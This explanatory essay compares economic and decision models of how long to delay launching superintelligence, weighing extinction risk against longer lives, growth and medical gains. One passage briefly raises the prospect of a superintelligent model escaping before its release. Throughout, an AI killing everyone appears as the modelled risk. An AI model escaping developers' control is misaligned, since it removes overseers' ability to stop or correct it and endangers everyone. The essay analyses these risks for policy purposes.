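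Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, favoured safety over speed. He estimated that the nearby galaxies could support so many people that every second of delay in settling them forgoes more than 10 trillion lives. Even so, he concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a 1% chance of losing a billion-year future is as bad as a delay of 10 million years. People can delay a technology by only years or decades.

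His two papers are consistent. In 2003 he wrote that someone who counts only existing people must balance the risk of extinction against the risk that those people will die of old age before the benefits arrive. In 2026 he worked out what that view implies and left the question of future generations for later work.

Counting future people supports delaying advanced AI only if the delay lowers the total risk, including the risk from other dangers. Suppose that pandemics and wars carry a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, and that a safe superintelligence would remove it. A year's delay would then have to lower the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points to reduce the total. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed AI against other dangers and was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few per cent.

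Governments can justify considerable caution without settling this dispute. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that the argument from future generations would demand extreme sacrifices from people today, so democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The economist Charles Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Americans' usual willingness to pay for safety implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. Jones finds that, in most of the scenarios he considered, this justifies spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk from AI. Such spending might make AI safer without delaying it.

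### The best delay for people now alive

Bostrom's simplest model from 2026 compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people live for another 40 years on average. With it, he assumes, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when:

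(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

A second model allows people to wait while researchers make the technology safer. The best delay is:

(1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the starting risk, *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch. If the formula gives zero or less, people should not wait.

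| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest worthwhile delays come when safety work moves at a moderate pace. Waiting usually achieves too little to be worthwhile if the work is very slow, and researchers soon finish the useful part if it is very fast.

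The best delay depends strongly on how people value the distant future. With a starting risk of 50% and safety work that removes 1% of it a year, the best delay in the table is zero. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, it becomes 29 years.

Bostrom also tried a version in which life after the launch is twice as good and extra years gradually lose value. If the risk starts at 20% and a tenth of the remaining risk is removed each year, the best time to launch is after 1.1 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still about 18%.

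One simplification biases these models towards shorter delays. To get an average of 40 more years of life, Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. Among 8 billion people, that means 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. With the real death rate in his formula, a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress would justify a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. The true answer is somewhat lower than 11 years, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

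### How fast extra wealth loses value

Bostrom's results depend mainly on longer lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with wealth. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as:

yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

People in the United States value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption. Multiplying a yearly risk of 1% by 6 gives 6%, which is less than 10%, so people should use the AI. If the yearly risk were 2%, the product would be 12% and they should stop at once.

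The multiple rises as people get richer, and they should stop when it reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra wealth loses value to them.

| How extra wealth affects well-being | Years of using AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same amount | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| Each doubling halves the distance to a ceiling | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
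| Each doubling cuts that distance by three-quarters | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Jones finds the assumption in the first row unappealing because it would justify almost any risk of extinction in return for infinite wealth. If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount to it.

Jones's answer changes if AI also lengthens lives. In a second model, the risk of extinction comes all at once, when people adopt AI. Under the assumption in the middle row, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for faster growth alone, but up to 29% if AI also halves death rates. Jones explains that longer life offsets the risk of death directly, whereas extra wealth soon adds little value. His calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many would consider extinction worse.

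When Jones gave much more weight to the future, in a version with both infinite wealth and halved death rates, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%. This is a reason not to give up AI forever, but not a reason to hurry. Jones compares using AI with never using it, and refusing it denies longer lives to every later generation. Bostrom's 2003 conclusion looks like the reverse because he compared sooner with later, and a delay denies those benefits only to people who die before it ends.

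### Whether waiting lowers the risk or only postpones it

Jones left out the possibility that AI becomes safer while people wait. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses to Jones's model. A coding error affected the first results. With the corrected code, released in August 2025, a pause was best in some cases.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that industries can adopt one by one. In their main example, people initially think there is a 20% chance that the technology has disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using the technology cannot then give it up. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster would lower that 20% estimate to about 8%, and 40 years would lower it to about 3%. Industries where the damage would be smallest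 should therefore adopt first, and the others should follow as the estimate falls.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, so faster improvement calls for slower adoption. A short delay also gives up less when growth is rapid. If the possible damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption. Companies in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the harm, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes or a temporary ban in the most dangerous industries.

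This is a good argument for keeping AI out of critical systems at first, but a weaker one for delaying the creation of superintelligence. The disaster in the model leaves people alive, and half of the affected industries can go back to the old technology. Years without a disaster are reassuring only if the danger had a chance to appear, so years without superintelligence are little evidence of whether it will be safe.

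Bostrom instead relies on research to lower the risk. He expects it to work best after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one scenario, that system is five years away. The risk falls at 5% a year until then, at 70% a year for the next few months, and at 25% a year for the year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause before release is about nine months. Bostrom advises developing such a system quickly and then taking longer to release it.

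That advice works only if the danger begins when developers release the system. But Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, note that OpenAI had not yet released the models behind the Hugging Face break-in. If a superintelligent model escaped the same way, a pause before release would come too late.

A badly designed pause could even raise the risk. Bostrom warns that research might move to armed forces or less careful countries, and that chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden when it ends. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may reject a later one that would do more good. A pause could also become permanent. He is more favourable to a leading developer using its lead to pause, since that kind of pause ends when a rival catches up. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so his warnings are reasons to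 design a pause carefully rather than evidence that pauses usually fail.

### How soon medicine would benefit

Most of these calculations depend on how many deaths AI would prevent. Mint reports that Anthropic's chief executive said AI could cure most human diseases within a decade. Drug company executives are sceptical. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, recalled a technology leader who expected AI to cure 90% of human disease in seven years, and called the claim "complete BS". Leiden knows the industry well, but his remark is an opinion.

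Some evidence suggests more modest gains. *Must AI cure cancer?*, an essay in a pro-growth newsletter, cites a Goldman Sachs analysis of about 100 drug candidates developed with AI. Their overall success rate was about 10%, compared with a historical rate of about 6%. With so few candidates, some of the difference could be luck. Goldman Sachs also estimates that AI could shorten drug development, which takes 10 to 15 years, by about three years. Both improvements would be valuable, but neither comes close to preventing half of all deaths.

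Testing drugs on people takes most of the remaining time. Amodei has suggested that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues in reply that a better drug is more likely to pass a trial but does not shorten it. For example, researchers can predict unusually well from rats which drugs will work against osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, and 84% of the final-stage trials succeed, compared with an average of 58%. But fractures are infrequent, so each trial must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development. Proving that a drug slows ageing could take decades.

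Slow clinical trials reduce the harm from delaying AI less than they seem to. If trials take ten years, delaying AI by a year still delays its treatments by a year. A year's worth of patients still die, though the loss comes later. The loss is smaller only if AI's new drugs would have had to queue for trials anyway, or if ordinary research would have found the same treatments first.

A better reason to expect a smaller loss is that medicine may not need the AI that a pause would delay. Goldman Sachs measured gains from AI tools that already exist. Fist and Khan accept that slowing AI could postpone cures, so they would limit only the most dangerous automated AI research, and only if necessary. They would move staff and computers to safety work and to applied tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If AI still available during the pause could provide half the medical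 benefit, the break-even figure would fall from 0.375 to about 0.19 percentage points.

Progress against ageing without superintelligence would make much longer delays acceptable. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would expose them to less risk of death than waiting 10 years does now. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

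### What the calculations cannot settle

Nobody has measured the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, or how much a year of research would lower it. In Bostrom's table, if the risk starts at 50%, the optimal delay goes from zero to more than nine years when yearly progress in reducing it goes from 1% to 10%. Experts' estimates of these numbers differ by far more than that, so the formulas are useful for working out what someone's beliefs imply, but not for deciding which beliefs are correct.

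They also do not settle whose interests count. Old and seriously ill people have the most to gain from an early launch because they may die before a later one, while healthy young people have less to lose by waiting. But people do not always favour the timing that would, on Bostrom's assumptions, extend their own lives. Häggström, aged 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he fears AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent.

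In an online discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that, by the paper's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom said in the discussion that he would not defend as correct a view that counts only existing people, but that he studied it because it might be one part of a more plausible view.

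A fixed delay is also a poor plan if people can learn more while they wait. Bostrom's last model adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The tests usually expose a system that is almost certain to cause disaster, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The best policy is to launch soon after repeated passes and wait after failures. In one scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and in another it lengthens the wait from 1.3 years to 3.2. Developers benefit from testing only if they are willing to hold back a launch when a system fails.
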